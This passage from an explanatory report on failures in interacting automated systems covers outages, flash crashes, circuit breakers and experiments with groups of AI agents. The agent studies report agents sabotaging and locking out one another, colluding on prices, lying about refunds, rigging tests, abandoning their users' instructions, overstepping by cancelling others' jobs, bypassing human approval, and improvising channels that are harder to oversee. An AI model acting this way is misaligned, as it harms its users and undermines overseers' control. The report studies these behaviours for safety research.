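1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
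2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting plans that were many versions old.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use, and with it every address for the database.

Other computers could no longer find DynamoDB, and the deletion left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. Both Enactors had followed their instructions, and the fault would not have occurred with only one. AWS had installed several copies of the Enactor for reliability, so the failure is a clear example of Perrow's point that a safety measure can create a new way to fail.

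Engineers restored the addresses in about two and a half hours, but by then the failure had spread to EC2, AWS's server-rental service. EC2 uses the database to renew a "lease" on each physical machine every few minutes, and without a lease it cannot start new virtual servers on that machine. Many leases had expired during the outage. When the database came back, EC2 tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which took until 5:28 a.m.

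New servers then started faster than the network could register them. These servers, including some that were working, failed automatic health checks and were removed from service, then returned when they passed the next check. The extra checking overloaded the health-check system and triggered another safeguard, which removed more working capacity. Engineers switched that safeguard off at 9:36 a.m. The last of the main services recovered at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the original fault was fixed.

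AWS owned every part of this chain, so it could trace the sequence and turn off the address programs worldwide until it had corrected them. By contrast, Aldrich and colleagues note that analysts of the flash crash could not see the specifications of the trading programs active that day, so they had to infer from the trades how the programs had interacted.

### AI trading and correlated behaviour

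The programs in these cases followed fixed rules. Financial regulators now also have to consider systems that learn their own strategies, and they worry that many of these systems will do the same thing at once.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, published an assessment of AI. It warned that firms using more advanced AI for trading might take increasingly similar positions, partly because they rely on the same models or data, and then sell together under stress. The committee also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that it profits from market stress and act to make such stress more likely. It said AI could also make markets more efficient by using information better.

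In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, listed market correlations among its main concerns about AI, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks and lacked good data. The AWS outage ten days later, which AI did not cause, showed the danger of depending on one supplier.

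In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, and called for stress tests that simulate an AI-driven market shock.

These warnings describe a plausible mechanism, not a crash that AI trading has already caused. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms said that only 2% of their uses of AI made decisions fully autonomously. That figure is two years old and covers all uses, from fraud checks to customer service, so it is weak evidence about trading. The flash crash is more useful evidence because it shows that different kinds of programs can cause a collapse together. The fund company's selling program and the high-frequency traders used quite different strategies, and each worsened the other's effects.

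### What circuit breakers can stop

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses trading after an extreme price move. Kirilenko and colleagues explain how one worked on 6 May. Some investors leave "stop" orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a set level, and one such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The exchange's system paused trading when a chain of these orders would have moved the E-mini beyond a fixed range, which was six index points at the time. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction at a single price.

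A pause interrupts the feedback between trading and prices and gives buyers time to come in. The 2014 version of their paper therefore recommends short pauses with coordinated reopenings rather than a tax on fast trading, which slower investors would probably end up paying. A five-second pause seems to have been enough in 2010, because no news had changed what the companies were worth.

Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause ended the crash. Reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later. Shortly after the pause, when the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers call this finding tentative, and the pause may have been needed for the data to recover.

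After the crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, and later a system called limit up-limit down. It blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading in a share whose price stays at the edge of the band. A 2017 white paper, summarised in the SEC's *Research and Analysis*, found fewer large, short-lived price swings under this system than before single-share breakers were introduced. Other changes between the two periods may explain some of the improvement.

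Pauses can also spread disruption if they cover only part of a connected market. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in volatile shares while other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators at first suspected this had made matters worse, though their final report did not treat it as a dominant cause. On 24 August 2015, limit up-limit down triggered 1,278 pauses. With so many shares halted, traders struggled to value the funds that held them, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

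Expecting a pause can cause investors to sell. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. It closed them twice in the first four trading days, as investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities then suspended the rule. A circuit breaker also cannot restore lost value, so if bad news is true, prices will fall again when trading resumes.

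Price-based circuit breakers are a poor defence against a failure like Knight's. The firm lost an average of about $1.16 on each of 397 million shares, which for many stocks is too small a move to halt trading. An internal limit on the size of the firm's positions would have worked much better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to the program that sent the orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, so at the average rate they would have passed the limit within a second.

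After its outage, AWS is adding a similar limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. AWS can impose this limit because it controls all the systems involved. A stock exchange can also halt all trading on its own market, but it cannot make trading firms keep their programs running when the market reopens.

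## AI agents that meet other agents

The booksellers' programs could affect each other only by changing a price, so Eisen could predict the price ten rounds ahead from two numbers. An AI agent, built on a language model and equipped with tools, has no fixed set of actions. If told to sell the same book, it could also write to the rival seller, edit the listing or look for another supplier. Researchers can't calculate in the same way what such agents will do, so they mostly put several of them in a simulated workplace or market and record what happens.

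Agents can also send each other messages. This could let them agree to divide themselves between routes, which drivers on a road network can't do, but it could also let them agree on a price. Like simpler services, agents draw on limited resources for different clients, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports such experiments with Claude, the company's family of language models. In one, three copies of the same model each had instructions to convert a program on a shared server into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

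Copies of every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one withdrew, and some in a truce, while others did not end at all.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce rather than in force, withdrawal or unsettled conflict. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Most conflicts between copies of Opus 4.8 or the two Mythos models ended within two hours.

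The agents sometimes did a good deal of damage before reaching a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this. A truce also didn't guarantee users a say. In many of the successful runs, the agents cleaned up and asked for a human to step in, but in several Mythos 5 runs they held a contest to find the fastest version of the program. In one, the agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their own users' instructions.

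This is a system-level failure because an agent alone on the server would have had no other agent to fight. But the readiness to escalate is a property of the model, and a developer can measure it and try to train it away. The booksellers had no similar fix, since neither pricing rule was faulty by itself.

### Copies that make the same choice

When 30 copies of one model all started building a game together at once, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a simulated writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

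A duplicate name is a small nuisance, but the same tendency can exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that repeated their requests up to 30 times a second, which helps an agent only if the others don't do the same. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

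In another experiment, between three and eight agents sold the same product. Each had the same wholesale cost and instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they didn't, they used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls both collusion. The evidence is weaker for the agents without a private channel, because identical sellers would also charge the same price if competition had driven prices down to cost, and Anthropic doesn't say how high these prices were.

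Training can reduce such behaviour without removing it. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run a business, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and did not lie about refunds.

Agents also don't always act on a plan to collude. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a secret channel during tasks on which a whole group was supposed to cooperate. Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude without being told to, but agents often planned collusion in their messages and then didn't carry it out. A monitor would therefore have to read messages to catch the attempts, and check actions as well to avoid overstating the harm.

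### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also fail when they share a goal and have no reason to compete. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while spending an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

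In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all copies of the same model. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The pattern reversed on a second task, in which a news recommender had to trade off views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a model will behave in a team from its general ability or from its behavior on one other task.

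Safety and low cost conflict, so a team that caught fewer cases also spent less. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as correct because they think it reflects how a fully informed decision-maker would weigh safety against cost.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it endangered patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 3.9 points after accounting for these behaviours.

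That probably makes the explanation sound more precise than it is. The model that labelled the transcripts already had each program's results, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap.

The results of the attempted remedies fit this explanation fairly well. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped, even when the reviews focused on safety. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety also failed. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the score by 26.4 points over an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the gain rose to 31.8 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy. The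 specification alone added 15.2 points, apparently by making each agent more cautious, although the agents did not test more.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

A safety lead can be effective when a team has one employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people and share a resource too small for all their requests. It compared a coordinator agent that handled everyone's requests with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives the results for two Claude models in three of the settings. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value.

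| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget: value of the work completed | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers' queue before a release: value of the code added in time | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A full clinic's calendar: urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

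In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the teams did.

The coordinator resembles the planner in Braess's network, but many of the agents' failures had a simpler cause than conflicting interests. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%.

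In the group orders, an agent often completed the purchase before reading its messages. The user's request had been sent to that agent in at least 94% of completed orders, but it was in the text the model was working from in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With the rule, 73.1% of them succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun unchanged.

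The best remedy depended on the cause. When only a designated lead could check out, 47.4% of the failed orders succeeded, barely more than with a retry. In the computing budget case, where nobody was setting priorities, adding a lead improved Claude teams of every size.

Groups of agents often failed even when their members had the facts they needed. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams at the clinic failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run. Anthropic found a related weakness in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but groups of Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time and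 groups of other models 17% to 36%.

More communication didn't always help. Opus 5 teams at the clinic succeeded 69.5% of the time when their agents could message each other, and 81.0% when they could not and relied on shared patient notes. The teams often failed because they booked urgent patients on a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Stricter booking instructions, with reminders to act on what other callers said and to book before ending the call, raised the ordinary team's success to 95.3%. The coordinator succeeded 84.3% of the time without those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that the team was the better arrangement.

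Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents meeting by chance in a shared workspace may have no lead. Rival firms would also be reluctant to hand their plans to one coordinator.

### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

These experiments suggest that good behaviour in one agent does not ensure good behaviour in a group. There is also a proof of this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people stop or correct it.

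Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the underlying model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), where an agent can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether its action would do good and trusts the human to judge correctly, it has no reason to bypass the human, who will allow a good action and block a bad one.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the model to several agents. An early version of the paper illustrates the problem with two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each system can respond immediately or wait for approval, and the table shows how each country values the outcomes.

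| | System B acts | System B waits |
|---|---|---|
| System A acts | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 4, B: 2 |
| System A waits | A: 2, B: 4 | A: 6, B: 6 |

If B is switched off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. The same is true of B, so a tester who examined either system alone would call it corrigible. When both are running, there are two equilibria. If each expects the other to wait, both wait and get 6 each. If each expects the other to act, both act and get 3 each.

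In the published version's example, bypassing the human is the only equilibrium in which each agent settles on a single choice. Two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes makes the wrong choice, so waiting carries a risk. If an agent's estimate of the value of acting follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it prefers to wait only when

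|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where β measures how error-prone the manager is. Both σ² and β are 1 here, which makes the limit 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48, so by itself it would wait.

Each agent also expects the other's campaign to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%. If the second agent launches without asking, the first agent's launch would move 40% of the money from a campaign it expects to lose 0.48 to one it expects to earn 0.48, an expected gain of 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. The variance of that gain is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the limit for waiting drops to 0.16. The expected gain is above that limit, so the first agent launches too. The second agent reasons the same way about the first, and both bypass the manager. By their own estimates, both would have done better if both had waited.

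Corrigibility carries over to a group of any size if the value of the agents' joint action is the sum of the separate values. The other agents' choices then add the same amount to the value of each of an agent's options, so they cannot change which option is best. Agrawal and colleagues show that even adding a constant to the sum can prevent corrigibility from carrying over.

The agents in the proof choose at the same moment, cannot talk and do not revise their beliefs. If they could talk, they might agree to wait, or they might find new ways to mislead each other. The proof shows that testing agents separately cannot guarantee that the group is corrigible, but it does not estimate how often real agents would bypass people. The result is a precise example of the gap that Rushby described in ordinary software.

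### From copies of one model to mixed groups

Within each group, most of these experiments used copies of a single model, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic or researchers it funded. Agents in general use will come from several companies and work from different instructions. Anthropic expects them to vary more than its own test agents did, though still less than people do.

Even a trivial difference between copies can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents, each choosing between two resources, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. The researchers put a different random number in each agent's instructions. With one model, total requests for A hardly changed (158 of 216, compared with 160 without the numbers), but the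 choices within each group became more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job. The simulated freight market suggested that buying models from different companies is a less certain way to get variety.

Mixed groups may also find it harder to end a conflict. A truce needs everyone's agreement, and each Mythos 5 agent in Anthropic's experiment faced two others with the same inclination to settle. Models differ in how often they interfere with others' work. With the shared computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and none for Opus 5 agents. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an Opus 5 agent sharing a budget with the other models might leave its user worse off, although Paliskara and colleagues did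 not test mixed teams.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates the danger with a story about 100 fishing boats. After a radio warning that whales are near, 90 boats turn back. The other 10 return with a full catch, which gives the 90 a reason to ignore the next warning. Similarly, making each AI model more restrained helps less if restrained agents lose business to less restrained ones.

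Newer models did better on several tests. Mythos 5 reached truces and used scattered facts more often, and it was better at discounting a source that lied. In that last test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes gave false reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Progress was less straightforward when groups of up to 80 agents built a game together. Copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 produced hundreds of conflicting changes that never entered the shared code. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. The sepsis task was a clear exception to the general improvement, because Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested,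 had the largest gap between teams and single agents.

The longest-running observation of a mixed group is the AI Village, where 27 agents built on several companies' models work towards common goals for eight hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a project in which the agents offered charities a web tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded it as evidence that the tool was useful, then repeated and inflated the claim until they were telling people that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people. The Village has no control group, so it is unclear whether a single agent would have made the same mistake, but using a mixture of models did not prevent it.

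Agents have also cooperated where nobody intended them to. In incidents disclosed in 2026, agents with no approved way to communicate improvised their own channels and used them to organise. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) and Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describe these incidents.

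## Whether these failures are already happening

Most of the evidence on groups of AI agents comes from simulations. Simpler services have affected real people for years, but the evidence against them varies greatly in quality. Four questions help to sort the cases:

- Has anyone measured the harm?
- Has anyone shown that the algorithm caused it?
- Did the harm require more than one system?
- Did the operator intend the outcome, or find out about it and accept it?

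A case counts as an established failure only if someone has measured the harm and traced it to the algorithm. We then use the number of systems involved to distinguish a fault in one system from a fault in how several interact. It also matters whether the operator wanted the system to behave as it did, because people disagree about whether a system that does what its operator wants can be misaligned.

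### Six cases compared

| Case | Harm measured? | Algorithm shown to cause it? | More than one system needed? | Operator intended or accepted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol prices in Germany | Yes, as wider margins | Good evidence, though researchers had to infer which stations used the software | Yes, in markets with two or three stations | The stations gained, but their intentions are unknown |
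| Hiring through one vendor | Partly: repeated rejections, but not how many were mistakes | Partly, since nobody knows how good the applicants were | Yes, to shut a person out everywhere | Employers wanted to screen people out; nothing suggests that they wanted the overlap |
| Feed ranking | Yes for angrier content and small changes in attitude | Yes for those effects; not for wider polarisation | No: one ranker, with its users and writers | Facebook did not set out to cause it, but would not let a wider repair cost it much engagement |
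| Flash crash of 2010 | Yes, in prices and cancelled trades | Yes for the trading programs together; their shares of the blame are disputed | Yes | No |
| Health-care score | Yes, as sicker Black patients missing out | Yes | No | The choice of cost as the target was deliberate; the racial gap apparently was not |
| Insurance claims | No | No | Yes for the growth in appeals; no for a wrongful denial | Disputed in court |

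The petrol stations and the flash crash are the best evidence that system-level failures have already happened. The crash hurt some of the firms whose programs took part in it, while higher petrol margins hurt only the customers. The health-care score is the best-documented failure of the six, but a single system caused it. There have been many accusations in the insurance dispute, but nobody has measured an effect.

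The quality of the evidence depends heavily on who could get the data. German petrol prices are public, regulators had account-level records of the trades in 2010, and researchers obtained the health-care score's inputs and outputs. Nobody outside the insurers has comparable records of their decisions. The evidence for the weak entries in the table may therefore be limited more by missing data than by how little harm occurred.

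### Russell's argument about feeds

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, regards social media feeds as misaligned AI that already affects billions of people. In a World Economic Forum podcast soon after his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, he said the algorithm represents a person only as a click history, perhaps the last 1,000 items shown and whether the person clicked on each. The algorithm may get the most clicks over the long term by changing people's tastes, as in the example of the conspiracy videos. Russell thinks this makes people easier to predict.

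Russell thinks polarisation is a by-product that the platforms did not intend. But when an algorithm earns a lot of money, there is pressure to leave it alone. He also expects the outcome to get worse as AI improves and algorithms learn more about human psychology.

Others share his view of feeds. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) says that click-maximising recommenders spread clickbait and misinformation, and cites this as a real case of an AI system's goal diverging from people's preferences. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that platforms have had to deliberately push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings. They would have had less need to if the measure they were optimising had matched what they wanted.

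Russell's argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that rankers promote content people would rather not see, which the audit of Twitter supports for political tweets. The second is that rankers learn to change people so that they will click more. Russell called the evidence for this suggestive but not conclusive, and relied partly on mathematical models. The field experiment on X showed that a ranked feed can change some opinions and the accounts people follow. It did not show that the ranker chose posts because they would have that effect, since an angry post that gets clicks today will rank highly even if it never changes anyone.

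If the operator rewards the ranker only for the response to the next post, the training gives it no credit for changes that improve responses a month later. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists long-term planning as one of four features that make a system more of an agent. The others are pursuing a measurable goal, acting without human intervention and working out for itself how to reach the goal. But short-sighted training doesn't guarantee that a ranker won't shift users' interests, because the paper also cites research in which even simple predictive algorithms, depending on their training, could do this instead of predicting those interests better.

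A platform could test Russell's claim directly by training two otherwise identical rankers, one to get the next click and the other to get as many clicks as possible over several months. If he is right, the second should sometimes show people items they are less likely to click on now, and their later habits should change in a way that makes up for the lost clicks. Outsiders can't run this test at a realistic scale.

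### Blaming institutions or incentives

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the same feeds to a failure of markets and regulation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. They expect most large-scale harm, such as entrenched discrimination or the decline of the free press, to come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests.

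Narayanan and Kapoor compare social media with self-driving cars. When a car injures someone, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the manufacturer suffers for it. Cruise had a worse safety record than its competitor Waymo and fell behind partly because it lost its licence. On social media, they write, attributing harm is "extremely hard", so companies can neglect safety with few consequences. Competition from TikTok has also pushed other platforms to fill their feeds with more recommendations. Mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies similarly sacrificed safety to compete, until regulation made them bear the costs.

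This account fits the petrol stations and the feeds, where the operator gains and other people are harmed. It fits the flash crash less well, because the fund company drove down the price of the contracts it was trying to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system which took commands too literally would fail in less important work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. That argument applies to one system at a time, and the fund company's selling program and the petrol stations' software could each have passed a trial in less important work. They later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they should have made it clearer that resilience, the ability to adapt to unexpected developments, matters for diffuse harms as well as potential catastrophes.

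A third group argues that the algorithm did what its operator wanted, but that the operator had the wrong incentives. Rosenstein (2026), who helped create Facebook's like button, makes this case in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*. He had hoped the button would connect friends, but "addiction is more profitable than connection." He calls this economic misalignment, and argues that even an AI system that does exactly what people ask is dangerous if the economy rewards them for asking for harmful things.

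Rosenstein cites Meta's $17 billion settlement of a social media addiction case in August 2026, which included a promise to stop showing minors their like counts on Facebook and Instagram. A settlement doesn't establish that the like button caused addiction. Nick Couldry goes further in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), which is mainly about the most advanced models. He argues that extraordinarily powerful computing will inevitably conflict with the broad goals of human life if companies and states develop it almost exclusively for economic ends.

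Incentives explain the petrol prices well, since station owners want pricing software to raise their margins. They also help explain why Facebook hesitated over a fix that might have reduced its engagement measure. But they don't explain every case. The hospital wanted to save money but had no obvious reason to miss sick Black patients, and the score's manufacturer helped reduce the gap. An employer gains nothing by rejecting a good applicant over a game the applicant played ten months earlier.

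In the feed experiments, rankings designed to reduce hostility had little effect on how long people used the platforms, which is another reason for caution. Platforms might therefore be able to reduce hostility without losing much revenue. But a loss of a few seconds per user each day would be hard to detect in a trial and could still matter to a company with billions of users.

### Misaligned with whose purposes?

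Part of this dispute is about how to define alignment. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on recommender systems, defines it as agreement between an AI system's behaviour and the values of its principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. A feed has several possible principals. If the principal is the platform and the platform wants engagement, a ranker that increases engagement is aligned. If it is the user, Twitter's ranker was misaligned for political tweets. If it is the public, the answer depends on social effects that researchers still dispute. Petrol-pricing software can likewise be aligned with the station owner but not with the driver.

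Russell, Narayanan and Rosenstein could therefore agree on every entry in the table and still describe the cases differently. Lerman's term "functional misalignment" partly reconciles their descriptions, because it can apply to a system that works as its operator intends.

Some people worry that blaming "misaligned AI" lets companies avoid responsibility. Chan and colleagues reply that people remain responsible for a system even when it acts in ways its developers don't fully control. Similarly, courts can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employer did not direct each of the employee's actions. Chan and colleagues also call for attention to the economic incentives and company culture behind a developer's choices, a position close to Rosenstein's.

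Other disagreements are factual, and better data could settle them. They include whether rankers learn to change their users, how much feeds affect people who never see them, and whether a well-meaning operator would have caused the same harm. The evidence on the last question is already fairly good. The health-care score and the flash crash both did damage that their operators had little or no reason to want, so better incentives alone would not have prevented every case.

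### What incident databases record

To find out how common these failures are, one could start with public databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, added 108 numbered incidents between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and another 148 from May to July, according to a later roundup by Atherton. The numbering implies 109 in the months between, for a total of 365 in nine months.

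Few of the database's reports seem to concern interactions between systems. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* describes a project that uses a language model to classify 1,600 of the reports. The project's categories for AI safety failures include multi-agent risks. But the repository's *AI Incident Tracker* puts the overwhelming majority of reported safety failures under "lack of capability or robustness", meaning that a system did its own job badly. It also counts at most three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year.

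Much of the record is deliberate abuse. Systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of the reported incidents, and the classifier marked 51% of incidents as intentional. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the classifier, calls the method a proof of concept, so the exact percentages are tentative.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles a larger monitor from news articles. In autumn 2026 the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. A hazard is a case in which AI could plausibly cause harm but nobody has reported any yet, so the total is not a count of harmful events.

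An entry from September 2026 does concern interacting AI agents. The start-up Emergence ran a simulation with agents built on models including Claude, Gemini and Grok, and found that they developed their own shorthand and gave words new meanings, which made them harder for people to oversee. A simulation is evidence of a possible danger, not of harm to the public. The incidents disclosed in 2026 in which agents improvised their own channels are stronger evidence that real systems can combine in unplanned ways.

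Databases built from reports are poorly suited to harms that nobody notices as an event. Suppose pricing software adds one cent to a litre of petrol. A driver who buys 50 litres loses 50 cents, and ten million such purchases cost drivers €5 million. No driver loses enough to report it, and there is no distinct event for a newspaper to cover. The flash crash was easier to record because it had a clear start time, showed up on a price chart and led to a government inquiry.

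Even if someone reports a combined failure, it may be hard to classify. The classification scheme that the AI Incident Database uses has fields for who or what was responsible (a human, an AI system or something else) and whether the outcome was intentional. These fields work well for a fake video but less well for the $23.7 million book, where each program followed its seller's rule and neither seller had chosen the result.

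Operators also hold most of the information that outsiders would need to detect these failures. Russell complained that even Facebook's oversight board could not see the company's records of what users had been shown and clicked on. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that almost all popular platforms keep their recommender systems proprietary because they fear that people who knew the rules would game them. X is an exception because it published its ranking code, but outsiders can't tell how the ranking affected users without their data. The small number of recorded cases involving multiple systems is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare, though it doesn't show that they are common either.

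### Scenarios for power grids and welfare

Other researchers work out what might happen if systems still in development began to interact. Darius and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, wrote two such scenarios. They set one in the electricity grid because it could come to resemble fast financial markets, and a failure there could also cut off people's power. In this scenario, software agents manage household batteries and appliances, companies pool the spare power of many homes, and trading agents buy and sell it.

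A bubble starts when a favourable forecast about renewable energy leads several agents to buy. The price rises slightly, agents that follow trends buy too, and the trade press reports the rise, which attracts more buyers. Later, an event such as the failure of a large power plant makes the price drop suddenly. The forecast is an odd trigger, because a forecast of more wind or sunshine would normally make electricity cheaper, but a forecast of shortage could start the same loop. Darius and colleagues accept that mature trading agents would not follow prices blindly forever, and that agents betting against the trend could calm the market.

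Some links in this chain have precedents. Darius and colleagues cite a study that found that energy traders followed one another during crises and extreme oil price swings. They also cite a simulation of AI-driven electric-car charging companies, which they interpret as showing moderate tacit collusion. Their examples of power failures include Italy's 2003 blackout, when faults spread between the electricity and communications networks, and a 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine that cut off about 225,000 households. Neither power failure involved interacting AI agents, so the complete chain remains hypothetical.

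The welfare scenario describes implicit social scoring, a ranking of citizens that nobody designed. Citizens' agents apply for benefits, and government agents check the applications. One government agent wrongly marks a person as high-risk, perhaps because of their postcode. Other agencies receive the label without the evidence behind it. Their systems rely on similar data, so they produce the same label and seem to confirm it. Extra checks then discourage people from applying. The system treats the fall in applications as a fall in need, so the budget shrinks.

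The early steps are close to documented practice. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was used only in poor neighbourhoods, and the government could pass its risk labels to bodies such as the tax authority. The second inquiry into the Dutch childcare benefits affair found that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse. The evidence for the later steps comes more from experiments with artificial agents and from extrapolation. Darius and colleagues describe the whole analysis as prospective and know of no multi-agent systems yet in use in welfare.

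The false confirmation could do a lot of damage even with only two systems. Suppose each wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 honest applicants, or 500 people. If their errors are independent, only 25 people get both flags, and an official might reasonably treat two flags as a serious warning. If the second system reuses the first one's data and makes the same mistakes, all 500 get both. The official would then suspect 20 times as many honest people, and could not tell which case applied without knowing what data each system used.

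## Whether a world of narrow services would stay under human control

The power grid and welfare scenarios each cover one sector. A larger question is whether people would stay in control if AI services did most of the work in every sector. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have often pictured a single powerful system pursuing its own goals against its makers' wishes. A world of separate services need not contain such a system, but researchers disagree about whether its absence would be enough to keep people in charge.

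### Drexler's case for bounded services

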